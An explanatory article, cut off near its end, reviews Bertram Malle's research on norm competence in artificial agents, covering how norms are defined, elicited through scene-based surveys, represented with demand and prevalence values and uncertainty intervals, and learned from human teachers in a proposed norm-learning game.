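# Bertram Malle on norm competence in artificial agents and how they could learn norms

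## What a norm is and what an agent needs in order to have norms

Norm competence is the capacity to represent a community's norms, learn them, activate the ones a situation calls for and act on them. Most people use it without noticing, as when they lower their voices in a library or join the end of a queue. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, studies how this capacity works in the human mind and what a robot or other artificial agent would need to have something comparable. He trained in psychology, philosophy and linguistics at the University of Graz and earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1995. In *37. Social robots with Bertram Malle* (2019), a podcast interview with Ben Byford, he explained that he works on robots as a psychologist because, when engineers try to build a human ability into a machine, psychologists often discover that they do not know enough about how it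 works in people.

The work on robots took shape in 2014, when the US Office of Naval Research funded a project on "moral competence" in robots at Tufts University, Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Malle explained his reasons in an interview with Kevin Stacey for Brown's news site. A medical robot may face a cancer patient who begs for more morphine while the supervising doctor is out of reach. A robot might look after someone's ailing mother with no idea of politeness, respect or autonomy. If people build robots with duties like these, Malle argued, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". This argument applies only once robots have such duties, and does not settle whether anyone should give them those duties.

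Malle thinks a morally competent robot needs norms, among other things. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divided human moral competence into four components: a system of norms, with the language and concepts for talking about them; moral cognition and affect; moral decision making and action; and moral communication. In a 2019 handbook chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, they rearranged the scheme into two constituents (moral norms and a moral vocabulary) and three activities (judging, acting and communicating). All three activities depend on norms, since nobody can recognise, avoid or apologise for a violation without some grasp of the rule behind it. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, had already treated norms separately under the name "norm capacity".

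### The definition

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that one another do so. They count mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome as actions, along with visible behaviour.

The definition has two conditions, both about a community. Prevalence is the share of members who follow the norm, and normative demand is how strongly members require it of each other. These conditions follow an older distinction in social psychology between "descriptive" norms (what people do) and "injunctive" norms (what people think others ought to do), but Malle and his co-authors require both at once. They set no figure for "enough", although they later write that most members comply with a genuine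 norm.

They use coffee to show that a behavior can be common without being a norm. Many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand that others do the same, so the habit is a widespread preference. Queuing to order coffee is a norm because people do it and also expect everyone else in the shop to do it. A robot that counted only how often people do things could not distinguish the preference from the norm.

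Prevalence and demand usually rise together, and Malle and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, treating demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of the consequences. They also describe exceptions. When a community's norms are changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. In other cases, nearly everyone follows a norm that nobody strongly demands, because following it benefits them. An agent therefore has to estimate prevalence and demand separately.

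Norms differ from values in that they depend on context. A norm specifies what to do in a particular setting, while values such as fairness, freedom and dignity apply to a large class of actions in many settings. In the podcast interview, Malle said that being fair and just is important as a summary, but that people in a classroom rely on expectations about what to do next, which differ from the expectations in a home or a hospital. The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) count "showing respect" as an abstract norm, though it could equally be called a value. They add that norms probably express the general guidance that values provide.

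Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm. Criticism, isolation and punishment often follow a violation, and some theorists have made them part of what a norm is, but Malle and colleagues treat them as a result of normative demand. They offer a thought experiment in which everyone in a community follows a norm and expects others to follow it, so nobody has ever had to punish anyone over it. They argue that it would still be a norm. This seems right as a point about definition, but it does not show that norms last without enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists enforcing norms, along with identifying and adopting them, among the tendencies that people show from an early age. An agent can still use sanctions as evidence of how strong a demand is.

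The definition also does not require a norm to be good. A discriminatory rule qualifies if enough people follow it and insist on it. Coggins and Steinert (2023), who list Malle's work in the literature they criticise in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, object to the assumption that norms represent good behaviour which robots ought to learn. The definition does not include that assumption, but anyone who decides to build a robot that follows whatever meets the definition comes much closer to assuming it.

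### Having a norm and behaving as if one had it

Malle and colleagues distinguish three things that "having norms" can mean in ordinary talk. A norm exists in a community when the community meets the two conditions. An agent has a norm representation when it knows that the community meets them. An agent complies with the norm when it tries to follow the instruction because it knows this.

Correct behaviour cannot prove that an agent complies with a norm, because complying means acting because of the norm. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, give the case of a person behind a bookshelf in a library who keeps the noise down although nobody else is around, simply because one is quiet in libraries. A delivery robot might cross the same library in silence for any of three reasons, and an observer would hear no difference. It may have no loudspeaker.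 It may have learned from rewards to be silent near bookshelves, without any record of what visitors do or expect. Or it may hold the instruction to be quiet, together with estimates of how many visitors follow it and how strongly they demand it, and stay silent for that reason. The robot complies in Malle's sense only in the last case.

The difference matters when someone asks the robot for its reasons, or when a fire breaks out and it ought to shout. According to Malle and colleagues, a system that has only learned to match human behaviour can report that an action is best in the current situation, but cannot say which norm the action serves. It also cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it has no norms in memory to compare.

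This standard is demanding. Taken literally, it implies that a newcomer who knows that the locals insist on a rule, but not whether they follow it, does not yet represent the norm. "Knows" is also too strong, since Malle and his coauthors accept elsewhere that people's beliefs about prevalence can be wrong. It would be better to require only a belief, open to correction, about what others do and demand.

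Researchers who test language models have encountered the same gap between conduct and the reasons behind it. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and their co-authors call it the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also warn that existing evaluations of moral competence may be inadequate.

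### Six properties and what they require

Malle and colleagues derive six properties of human norms from the definition and some early experiments. Each property sets a requirement for any artificial agent that is to represent norms in a comparable way.

| Property of human norms | Requirement for an artificial agent |
|---|---|
| **Types:** norms prescribe, prohibit or permit | Mark each norm with its type and link the type to planning, so that prescriptions set goals and prohibitions stop them |
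| **Context sensitivity:** a norm applies in particular settings | Recognise the current context and activate the norms that belong to it |
| **Prevalence:** most members follow the norm and are aware that others do | Keep an estimate of the share who follow it, and update the estimate by watching and asking |
| **Graded demand:** communities insist on some norms more than on others | Keep a demand value for each norm, based on compliance, on what people say and on how they react to violations |
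| **Conflict resolved by demand:** when every option breaks some norm, the stronger norms weigh more | Compare demand values and choose the action with the lowest total cost of violation |
| **Structured organisation:** the norms for a context hang together, probably around a core | Store norms in a linked structure that reflects which of them occur together |

Support for the six is uneven. Context and prevalence are already in the definition. Graded demand adds to the definition but has good experimental support, and the rule for conflicts follows fairly naturally once demand comes in degrees. Structured organisation is the most tentative. The authors call a network with a core and a periphery "plausible" and admit that little is known about how people organise their norms.

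Permissions fit the definition awkwardly, because it covers instructions to act or not to act, and a permission is neither. The 2021 paper by Malle and colleagues names only prescriptions and prohibitions as the major types of norm, although its experiments also cover permissions. An agent still needs permissions, if only to distinguish actions the community has left open from actions the agent knows nothing about.

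The list describes what an agent should have but not how to build it. In *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), Malle, Rosen and colleagues asked which properties of norms a robot's architecture could implement. They proposed using behaviour trees, which are branching structures that a robot runs through to select its next action, and discussed unsolved challenges.

### Writing a norm down

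A machine needs its norms in a fixed format. Malle and colleagues consider an obvious one, the conditional: if context C holds, then action A is prescribed, prohibited or permitted. In symbols this is C → 𝔻(A), where 𝔻 is a "deontic operator" that stands for one of those three statuses. They note that this format has unattractive properties when the arrow is the plain conditional of classical logic.

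One of these arises because, in classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So "If you are in a library, singing is obligatory" is true of anyone standing in the street. Ernst Mally and, in 1951, Georg Henrik von Wright tried to combine an "ought" with such a conditional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* counts these attempts as failures.

A second difficulty appears when somebody has already broken a norm. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described it in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out the four sentences of his example:

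1. Jones ought to go and assist his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The story makes sense, and none of its sentences seems to follow from the others. Yet in standard deontic logic they contradict each other, because sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Rewriting sentence 2 as a plain conditional, "if Jones goes, then he ought to tell them", avoids the contradiction, but this version is true merely because Jones stays at home, so it adds nothing to the other sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same choice in many such systems, where the sentences either contradict each other or violate some other plausible condition, such as their independence.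 This is a practical problem for a robot, which will sometimes fail in a duty and must then work out what to do next.

The alternative in the 2019 paper is 𝔻(A, C), where the operator expresses a relation between an action and a context. A norm in this form is no longer true by default when the agent is in a different context. Malle and colleagues do not supply rules of inference for this relation, so they avoid Chisholm's puzzle rather than solve it. The format is sufficient for storing norms and looking them up by context.

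In 2020 Malle and colleagues extended it to a list of five elements:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the deontic operator, and its subscript f is the degree of normative demand, which the 2020 paper calls "deontic force". P is prevalence. The 2019 paper mentioned a proposal to express prevalence as a confidence interval around the demand value. Giving prevalence its own term fits the definition better, because a community can be quite certain that it demands something and still rarely do it.

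The two papers also number demand differently. On the 2019 scale 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. On the 2020 scale −1 is the strongest prohibition, 0 is permission and +1 is the strongest prescription. Take a norm that the 2020 paper proposes for a robot nursing assistant, to be quiet in a patient's room, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the demand is strong and that 95 per cent of the staff comply:

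- **2019:** 𝔻(be quiet, patient's room) = 0.9
- **2020:** N = ⟨hospital staff, patient's room, be quiet, +0.8, 0.95⟩

Doubling a 2019 value and subtracting 1 gives the 2020 value, if both scales have even steps. Confusing the two scales could make a prescription look like a prohibition. The 2020 paper gives "be efficient" a demand of 0.3 as an example of a mild prescription, but on the 2019 scale 0.3 would be a mild prohibition. All demand values below are on the 2020 scale.

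The numbers for a norm's strength need to be tied to the words people use. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle had English speakers rank and rate words by how strongly they express that a community wants or forbids something. He found five distinguishable levels on each side. Prescriptions run from "suggested" through "encouraged", "called for" and "expected" to "required", and prohibitions from "frowned upon" through "objectionable", "unacceptable" and "barred" to "forbidden". "Discretionary" is neutral. Malle's laboratory at Brown University lists a 2023 replication in Turkish by Chi and Aydin, so the gradation does not seem to be unique to English.

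The order of the words is much better established than the distances between them. Malle leaves open whether "encouraged" exceeds "suggested" by the same amount as "called for" exceeds "encouraged", and neither of the papers on robots gives a table for converting the words to numbers. A designer can safely give "required" a higher value than "expected", but it is an assumption that a norm at +0.8 is twice as strong as one at +0.4. This assumption matters once a robot adds up the penalties for breaking several norms.

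## Finding a community's norms and recording them

Before a robot can store norms in the format described above, someone has to find out the norms of its future community. To do this, Malle's group showed people photographs of ordinary places and asked about the norms there. They developed two tasks, which correspond roughly to recall and recognition in memory research.

### Naming norms and recognising them

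In the generation task, participants looked at a picture of a scene and had 60 seconds to type as many things as they could that one is "supposed", "allowed" or "not allowed" to do there. Each participant answered only one of these questions throughout and saw four of eight public scenes: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a public bathroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. The researchers then grouped answers that meant the same thing and calculated consensus, the share of people who named a given norm for a given scene.

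The detection task uses the resulting lists. Participants see the same pictures, each with 14 actions shown one at a time, and press a "yes" or "no" key to say whether each action is permitted there (or prescribed, or prohibited). Seven actions are local, meaning people in the generation task named them most often for that scene. The other seven are imported from the lists for other scenes. For permissions in the library, the local actions included reading and checking out a book, while the imported ones included running, from the jogging path, and eating, from the beach.

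Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, reported a generation experiment with 100 people and a detection experiment with 360. They recruited everyone through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and concentrated on permissions. These are the actions that people most often named as allowed in the library, with the average position at which each came up:

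| Permitted action | Average position | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2.1 | 84% |
| Studying | 1.8 | 68% |
| Sitting | 3.1 | 47% |
| Checking out books | 4.4 | 47% |
| Using computers | 5.3 | 32% |
| Learning | 6.0 | 32% |
| Being quiet | 7.5 | 32% |

Of the 56 top permissions, seven for each of eight scenes, only five appeared in more than one scene. In the detection task, people accepted 97.2 per cent of local actions and 66.1 per cent of imported ones. They accepted local actions far more often than the consensus figures suggested. Only a third of people had thought of using computers in the library, but when the researchers presented the library's seven local actions, people accepted them 99 per cent of the time. Asking an open question therefore misses many norms that people recognise at once.

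In 2020 Malle and colleagues compared prescriptions with prohibitions, using 80 people in the generation task and 100 in the detection task. Among the ten most frequently named norms of each type for each scene, 87.5 per cent of the prescriptions were unique to one scene, compared with 46 per cent of the prohibitions. People also listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, agreed less about the prohibitions and took longer to recognise them.

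A fuller analysis that Malle and colleagues published in 2021 gives these estimates for the detection task:

| Norm type | Local actions accepted | Imported actions accepted | Time to accept local | Time to accept imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

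People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than imported ones. Malle and colleagues infer that the picture had already brought the local prescriptions to mind. But people accepted local prohibitions more slowly than imported ones. The researchers could not explain this reversal, and in a replication then under way with new scenes, people accepted local and imported prohibitions equally fast. The researchers suggest that people retrieve most prohibitions only when they consider the action in question, since it would be inefficient to walk into a library and call to mind everything one must not do there.

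The wording of the question might have caused the difference, since "not allowed" contains a negation, which takes longer to process. To check this, the researchers asked some people whether the action was "forbidden" instead. They answered about 100 milliseconds sooner, but still more slowly than people answered any of the questions about prescriptions or permissions. Another generation experiment, with 120 people for each norm type, also used "forbidden". Again, people named fewer prohibitions, agreed less about them and gave fewer that were unique to a scene. This replication is stronger evidence than the number of papers, because the 360-person experiments of 2017 and 2021 appear to be the same one.

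This result means that designers who ask open questions will get a good list of prescriptions but a patchy list of prohibitions. This gap is serious because prohibitions rule out harmful actions. Designers can partly fill it by presenting people with candidate actions, as in the detection task, but someone still has to think of the candidates. For a robot nursing assistant, Malle and colleagues also recommend drawing the starting norm base from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews.

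### What the answers can support

The generation task makes norms look more specific to their context than they are. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle and colleagues write that 95 per cent of the prescriptions people mentioned "applied uniquely to one specific context". But the task measured whether people mentioned a norm for only one scene, and a norm can apply where nobody thinks to mention it. The detection task tests this more directly, and people accepted about half of the imported prescriptions and two thirds of the imported permissions. The rate depended heavily on the scene. People accepted 43 per cent of imported permissions in the library and 75 per cent on the jogging path, where little is forbidden.

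The researchers left out imported actions that would have been absurd in the new scene, such as checking out books in a public bathroom. Including them would have lowered the acceptance rate. But the eight scenes were very unlike one another, and two restaurants would presumably share far more norms than a restaurant and a cave. The data support the moderate claim that a scene strongly affects which norms come to mind and has a weaker effect on which norms people think apply.

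The high acceptance of local actions is also due in small part to how the researchers cleaned the data. In the 2021 analysis, they removed 17 of the 339 participants because they had said "yes" to very few local actions, assuming they had misunderstood the task or were not cooperating. This is a reasonable precaution, but it removes the people who disagreed most. Keeping them would have lowered the overall figure by only a few percentage points.

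A more serious problem is that the papers sometimes treat consensus as prevalence. The 2019 paper reports "prevalence rates" from 94 per cent for the norm people stated most often down to 21 per cent for the eighth. These are the shares of people who named each norm, and people can name a norm without obeying it. Nearly everyone might say that people are supposed to wash their hands in a public bathroom, including those who regularly don't. The 2020 paper likewise treats the share of people who recognise a norm as a measure of its prevalence. A robot that read these figures as rates of compliance would overestimate how often people follow some norms and underestimate it for others, since everybody may follow a norm that few think to mention.

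A further limitation is that norms belong to communities by definition, but the participants did not share a library or a workplace. They were online workers who judged photographs, and in the 2021 generation study their average age was about 35 and 82 per cent were white. Their agreement probably reflects a general culture that most of them know well. The staff of a hospital ward may have rules that no outsider could guess from a picture, so a designer would need to repeat both tasks with people from that ward.

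These surveys supply the context, the action and the type of norm in the five-part format ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. They supply the community only if the researchers recruit the right people. Researchers need other evidence for normative demand and prevalence.

### Measuring normative demand

Demand is the easier of the two to ask about, because English has many words for it. Malle developed the scale from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" through four studies. In the first, 120 online participants received 23 terms, either for prescriptions or for prohibitions, and dragged them into order from strongest to weakest. On average, one person's order correlated with the group's at 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. People in other studies showed similar agreement about how good or bad various actions were.

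Ranking forces people to put words in order even if they see no difference between them, so in the second study nearly 400 people rated terms on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the earlier ranks. Malle also split the terms into two overlapping sets to see whether a word's rating depended on the words around it. Ratings of the words in both sets differed by only 0.09 points on average.

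People roughly agree on how to order these words by strength, although the middle of the scale is less certain than the ends. In the second study, the ratings of "called for" and "expected" were statistically indistinguishable, but the final scale, which draws on two further studies, puts them on separate levels. The Turkish replication listed by Brown University cannot show that a particular Turkish word is as strong as a particular English one.

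All of this work measures the strength of words. To measure the strength of a norm, researchers would have to ask library users, for example, whether silence there is "expected" or "required". In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues propose using the vocabulary this way in the generation and detection tasks. Researchers could then rank norms by how strongly they demand compliance, which yes-or-no answers don't allow.

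### Are norms organised as a network?

A list of norms for the library does not show how the norms relate to one another. The 2019 paper suggests that people store them as a network, and illustrates this with a diagram of the prescriptions people named for the library picture. Each node is an instruction with its own value for normative demand, and a link between two nodes represents the probability that both come to mind in the same context. Strong or widely shared norms form the core, and weaker or less widely shared ones form the periphery. If the permissions in the table above followed this pattern, reading and studying would be in the core and learning would be further out.

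The size of each circle in the diagram shows how many people named that norm. Malle and colleagues also found that the norms clustered together and that people tended to name norms with more consensus earlier. The link between order and consensus is weak, with a correlation of −0.26 in the 2021 study, so consensus accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in when people named a norm.

Nobody has shown that these links between norms exist in memory, and Malle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for a network structure. They note that two norms can come to mind together without being linked. In a library, for example, desks might remind people of studying while shelves remind them of borrowing books. Malle and colleagues also expect norm networks to have "small-world" properties, which means that most nodes have only a few links but a short chain connects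 any two of them. Networks of word meanings have this property, but norms must be organised differently in some respects. "Table" and "chair" are closely related words, but the norms for the objects differ, since people are supposed to eat at a table and sit on a chair.

The core also probably does not contain the most important norms. Few people looking at a picture of a library would think to write that one must not set fire to the books, though hardly any library rule is more strongly demanded. A robot that ranked norms by how often people mention them would put this one near the bottom.

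### Turning answers into uncertainty intervals

A robot also needs to know how far to trust each norm it has recorded. If three out of three people say that visitors may talk in the library, the evidence is weaker than if 300 out of 300 say so, though the percentage is the same. Sarathy and colleagues handle this with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework that distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

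Malle and his colleagues attach an uncertainty interval [α, β] to every norm. The lower number, α, called belief, measures the evidence for the norm. The upper number, β, called plausibility, equals 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them represents the missing evidence. An interval of [0, 1] means that the robot has no evidence about the norm, whereas [0.5, 0.5] means that its evidence is complete and evenly split.

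The method takes a set of candidate norms that share a context and a type, such as actions that may be permitted in a library, and works through people's answers one person at a time:

1. Give every norm the interval [0, 1].
2. Write one person's answers as a string, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and a separate symbol for a missing answer.
3. For each norm, work out the belief and plausibility it would have if this person's answers were correct.
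4. Mix these values with the existing interval to get the new one.
5. Go on to the next person.

For step 3, let N be the norm and d the person's string of answers. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, a companion paper, give the formulas:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

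Here, of the possibilities that fit the answers, N ∩ d contains those in which the norm holds and d \ N contains those in which it does not. When a person has answered every question, the formulas give [1, 1] for a yes and [0, 0] for a no.

Step 4 is a weighted average:

α_new = p₁ × α_old + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

β_new = p₁ × β_old + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the robot relies on what it has already learned and how much on the new answers.

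Sarathy and colleagues have a symbol for missing answers but leave these answers out when they explain the algorithm. Applying the formulas to a missing answer gives [0, 1] because it fits both possibilities.

Suppose that four library visitors say whether reading and talking are permitted, and that p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2. These weights are illustrative, as the papers do not include the actual ones.

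| Visitor | Reading | Interval for reading | Talking | Interval for talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | [0, 1] | | [0, 1] |
| 1 | yes | [0.20, 1] | no | [0, 0.80] |
| 2 | yes | [0.36, 1] | yes | [0.20, 0.84] |
| 3 | yes | [0.49, 1] | missing | [0.16, 0.87] |
| 4 | yes | [0.59, 1] | no | [0.13, 0.70] |

The second visitor's "yes" to talking raises α from 0 to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and β from 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84. By the end, the robot has fairly good support for reading and nothing against it. For talking, it has a little support and rather more opposition.

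In this example, the third visitor's silence widens the interval for talking, as if some of the information from the first two answers had been lost. Skipping missing answers would avoid this. The order of the answers also affects the result. If the visitor who said "yes" to talking had come last, the interval would have ended at [0.20, 0.74], because constant weights favour recent answers. Favouring recent answers is useful when norms are changing, but in a survey the order of the participants is irrelevant. The algorithm sets new weights at each step, so a designer could choose them to make every answer count equally.

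### How well the intervals work

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on the answers of 30 people from the detection experiment. They chose six actions for the library and six for the jogging path, with running, sitting, walking and washing hands in both sets. The algorithm learned that running is acceptable on the path and unacceptable in the library. Its intervals narrowed towards the actual share of people who had said "yes" in each context. Simple counting would also give that share, so the main benefit of the method is that it also tracks how much evidence there is.

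The companion paper, which compares a library with a boardroom, gives the final intervals. Everyone had said that reading is permitted in the library, and the interval was [0.63, 1.0]. Only 42 per cent had said so of talking, and the interval was [0.27, 0.64]. The algorithm had no data about drinking in the library, so that interval stayed at [0, 1].

The intervals for reading and talking are both 0.37 wide, although people were unanimous about reading and divided about talking. Every answer, yes or no, multiplies the width by p₁, so the width depends on the number of answers and their weight. Sarathy and colleagues say the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement, but disagreement affects only where the interval lies.

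The midpoint can mislead too. For reading, it is about 0.82 even though nobody objected, because the interval began at [0, 1] and still reflects some of that initial ignorance. When no answers are missing, dividing α by 1 minus the width gives a better estimate of the share who said "yes". For talking, this is 0.27 / 0.63, or about 0.43, close to the true 42 per cent.

A narrow interval can still be inaccurate. In the same paper, two simulated agents moved from the library into the boardroom, where everyone had said that talking is permitted. One always identified the room correctly. The other was unsure near the door and counted what it observed there towards both rooms. This extra data made its final interval for talking in the library narrower than the first agent's but less accurate. The interval was [0.57, 0.78], and the true figure was 0.42.

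Ordinary speech would be harder to process than these survey answers. Someone who says "you don't have to whisper in here" rules out a requirement to whisper but leaves open whether whispering is optional or unwelcome. Dempster-Shafer theory can represent such a remark by assigning the evidence to both possibilities together. The 2017 method uses yes-or-no answers about one type of norm at a time, so it cannot represent a statement that could fit more than one type.

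People are also unreliable in ways that depend on the situation. A junior nurse may recite a rule because the head nurse is listening, and a visitor may be mistaken. The 2017 format allows for this by giving each source a weight, so a librarian could count for more than a first-time visitor. The test, however, gave all 30 participants the same weight, and in the formulas as printed, a source's weight cancels out whenever the person has answered every question. A designer who wanted the librarian to count for more would have to raise p₂ for the librarian's answers, and would first need a way to find out whom to trust.

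## Learning norms from evidence and from human teachers

Surveys can give a robot a first list of norms, but the list will have gaps and the community's norms will change, so the robot has to keep learning after it enters the community. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle and colleagues call norm learning the greatest challenge in designing such an agent. They start by sorting the evidence people learn norms from into four kinds: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

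### Four kinds of evidence

Instruction is the most direct kind of evidence about norms. A sign or a remark can state a norm outright. A remark can also indicate how common a behavior is ("everybody here is making a donation") or, through words such as "suggested" or "required", how strongly the norm demands it. But people seldom give such instructions. Few laws are on public display, and Malle and colleagues suspect that spoken instructions are rarer still. Instructions also leave a lot out. Telling a robot to be quiet around patients doesn't specify how quiet, or whether this includes a patient asleep in the corridor.

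Watching what people do provides far more data. A newcomer to a cafeteria can see whether customers clear their own tables, and children readily infer norms this way from the age of two or three. But observation reveals little about prohibitions, because when people obey one there is usually nothing to see. A robot could watch a hospital ward for a year without seeing anyone read another patient's file, and still not know whether it is forbidden or nobody has wanted to do it.

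An agent that learns by observation can also confuse norms with desires. On a warm day at the beach, many people queue at the ice-cream stand and many eat ice cream, but only queuing is a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest uniformity as a clue, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. The clue is weak, because walking upright is among the most uniform human behaviours and, as they point out, people do it because of their anatomy, not because of a norm.

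The consequences of behaviour are more informative. Everyone at the stand would rather order at once than wait, and people who give up a more attractive option are probably following a norm. Another sign of a norm is that the behaviour benefits others, as tipping and holding a door open do. A rare act that harms someone, such as taking another person's ice cream, suggests a prohibition. These signs are not conclusive, since someone who gives their ice cream to a stranger makes a sacrifice and benefits another person, yet nobody demands it. To use such evidence, an observer has to work out what people want and what they would have gained by acting differently. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no current algorithm could do this.

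Disapproval clearly reveals a prohibition. When people scold someone for jumping the queue, onlookers learn that the norm exists, and they learn something about the demand from the strength of the reaction. Praise is much less useful because it is rare. Nobody congratulates a customer for standing in line, because everyone expects it, and people tend to save praise for those who do more than a norm requires. They are even less likely to praise someone for not cheating in a test. A learner that relied on reactions alone would therefore find out about prohibitions only when somebody broke one, and would learn little about prescriptions. It would also hear little disapproval in a well-behaved community, even though Malle and colleagues note that this is where one would most want to "raise" a robot.

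### The case against relying on rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches others and infers which rewards would explain what they do. Researchers have proposed both as ways of teaching machines how to behave, but Malle and colleagues think neither is enough.

One of their objections is that learning by trial and error is unsafe, because the agent has to make errors and they do not want robots experimenting on people. An agent could train in a simulated world, but they suspect that building a world that reacts properly to every violation may be as hard as programming the norms directly.

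Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this danger because the agent only watches. But from watching, it can learn that people at the beach eat ice cream and queue without learning that they demand only the queuing of each other. More observation of the same kind will not necessarily help, because different sets of rewards can produce the same behaviour, as Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*.

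Malle and colleagues also argue that the method misses differences between roles. An agent that watched a classroom would learn how the students behave and infer that the teacher, who behaves differently, is violating norms. The designer can address this by including each person's role in what the agent records, so that it can learn one pattern for teachers and another for students. The confusion of norms with desires is a more serious problem, because it arises even when the agent has recorded everybody's behaviour correctly.

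Their most general complaint is that an agent trained in these ways doesn't represent norms, so it has none to state or compare. They mention exceptions, including algorithms by Kasenberg and Scheutz that learn explicit norms from observed behaviour and try to resolve conflicts between them. The complaint therefore applies to methods that learn only rewards, not to all learning from observation.

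They propose a hybrid in which researchers identify the legal, moral and social norms for a robot's role and community, and build them in. The robot then revises these norms using all four kinds of evidence, and asks for advice when it needs to. Some people will teach it badly or try to corrupt it, as users did in 2016 when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. Malle and colleagues reply that children also have bad teachers, and that communities must make up for them. This comparison is only partly reassuring, since a company can copy a bad lesson from one robot to thousands of others.

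### The norm-learning game

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle and colleagues turned the hybrid approach into a procedure. Researchers define the community and the robot's role, then identify the relevant norms and put them into a program that has no body yet, as its starting norm base. Community members play a norm-learning game with the program and correct its norms. Further rounds use a simulated robot in virtual reality. A physical robot starts work only when evaluations show that it obeys norms reliably and that users can trust it.

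Malle and colleagues describe the starting norm base as a cube whose dimensions are contexts, actions and degrees of demand. A slice through the cube gives the norms for one context. For a robot nursing assistant, they suggest starting with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway, the nurses' break room and a patient's room. More specific variants of these contexts are added later, because a robot that is quiet in a patient's room should still answer if the patient asks a question.

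Most of the robot's possible actions have no entry in a given slice, and the robot treats them as irrelevant there. This keeps the norm base small, but the robot cannot distinguish an action that nobody minds from a forbidden one that the researchers overlooked. Such oversights are likely because people name prohibitions less readily than prescriptions.

The game is meant to correct them. A teacher might tell the robot that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse has asked it to take Ms Jones's medication to her room. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher responds. Malle and colleagues list three errors that can come up:

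| Error | Example | How the teacher corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong context** | The robot thinks it is in the patient's room when it is in the hallway | Names the right context and may point out features that identify it |
| **Missing norm** | The robot plans to collect pain medication without asking anyone | Adds that it needs the chief physician's permission |
| **Wrong demand** | The robot enters through an open door without announcing itself | Says that announcing itself matters more, or gives the demand with a word such as "required" |

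Demand is the hardest to correct. Suppose the robot has stored a demand of +0.6 for entering the room and +0.4 for announcing itself. If a teacher says that the announcement matters more, the robot learns that announcing itself should have the higher value, but not whether that value should be +0.65 or +0.95. A higher value also does not express that the teacher wants the robot to announce itself before it enters, not instead of entering. Malle and colleagues recognise this and suggest linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events.

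The game is particularly useful for teaching prohibitions, because a robot can propose something forbidden without harming anyone, and the teacher can reject it. But a robot that starts with a good set of norms may seldom propose such things, so designers would probably have to make it suggest bad actions on purpose to find the prohibitions it lacks.

Human teachers also supply the reactions in the game, so no one has to build a simulated world that already contains the right norms. With many teachers, the robot could compare their answers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. This might lead people to notice contradictions in their own norms.

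In the first version that Malle and colleagues planned, the teacher would state the context in words, and the robot would have a limited set of actions and accept only a few fixed types of correction. They had not tested the full system when they proposed it in 2020.

### Testing the learner

Later studies tested parts of the idea. Hsiung and colleagues built a simulated agent that a teacher could either instruct, by naming the right action, or evaluate, by scoring the action it had just taken. The agent had to reach a goal on a 5-by-10 grid of coloured cells while avoiding prohibited colours. It began without knowing which of the five colours were good or bad, and kept an estimate of the reward for each.

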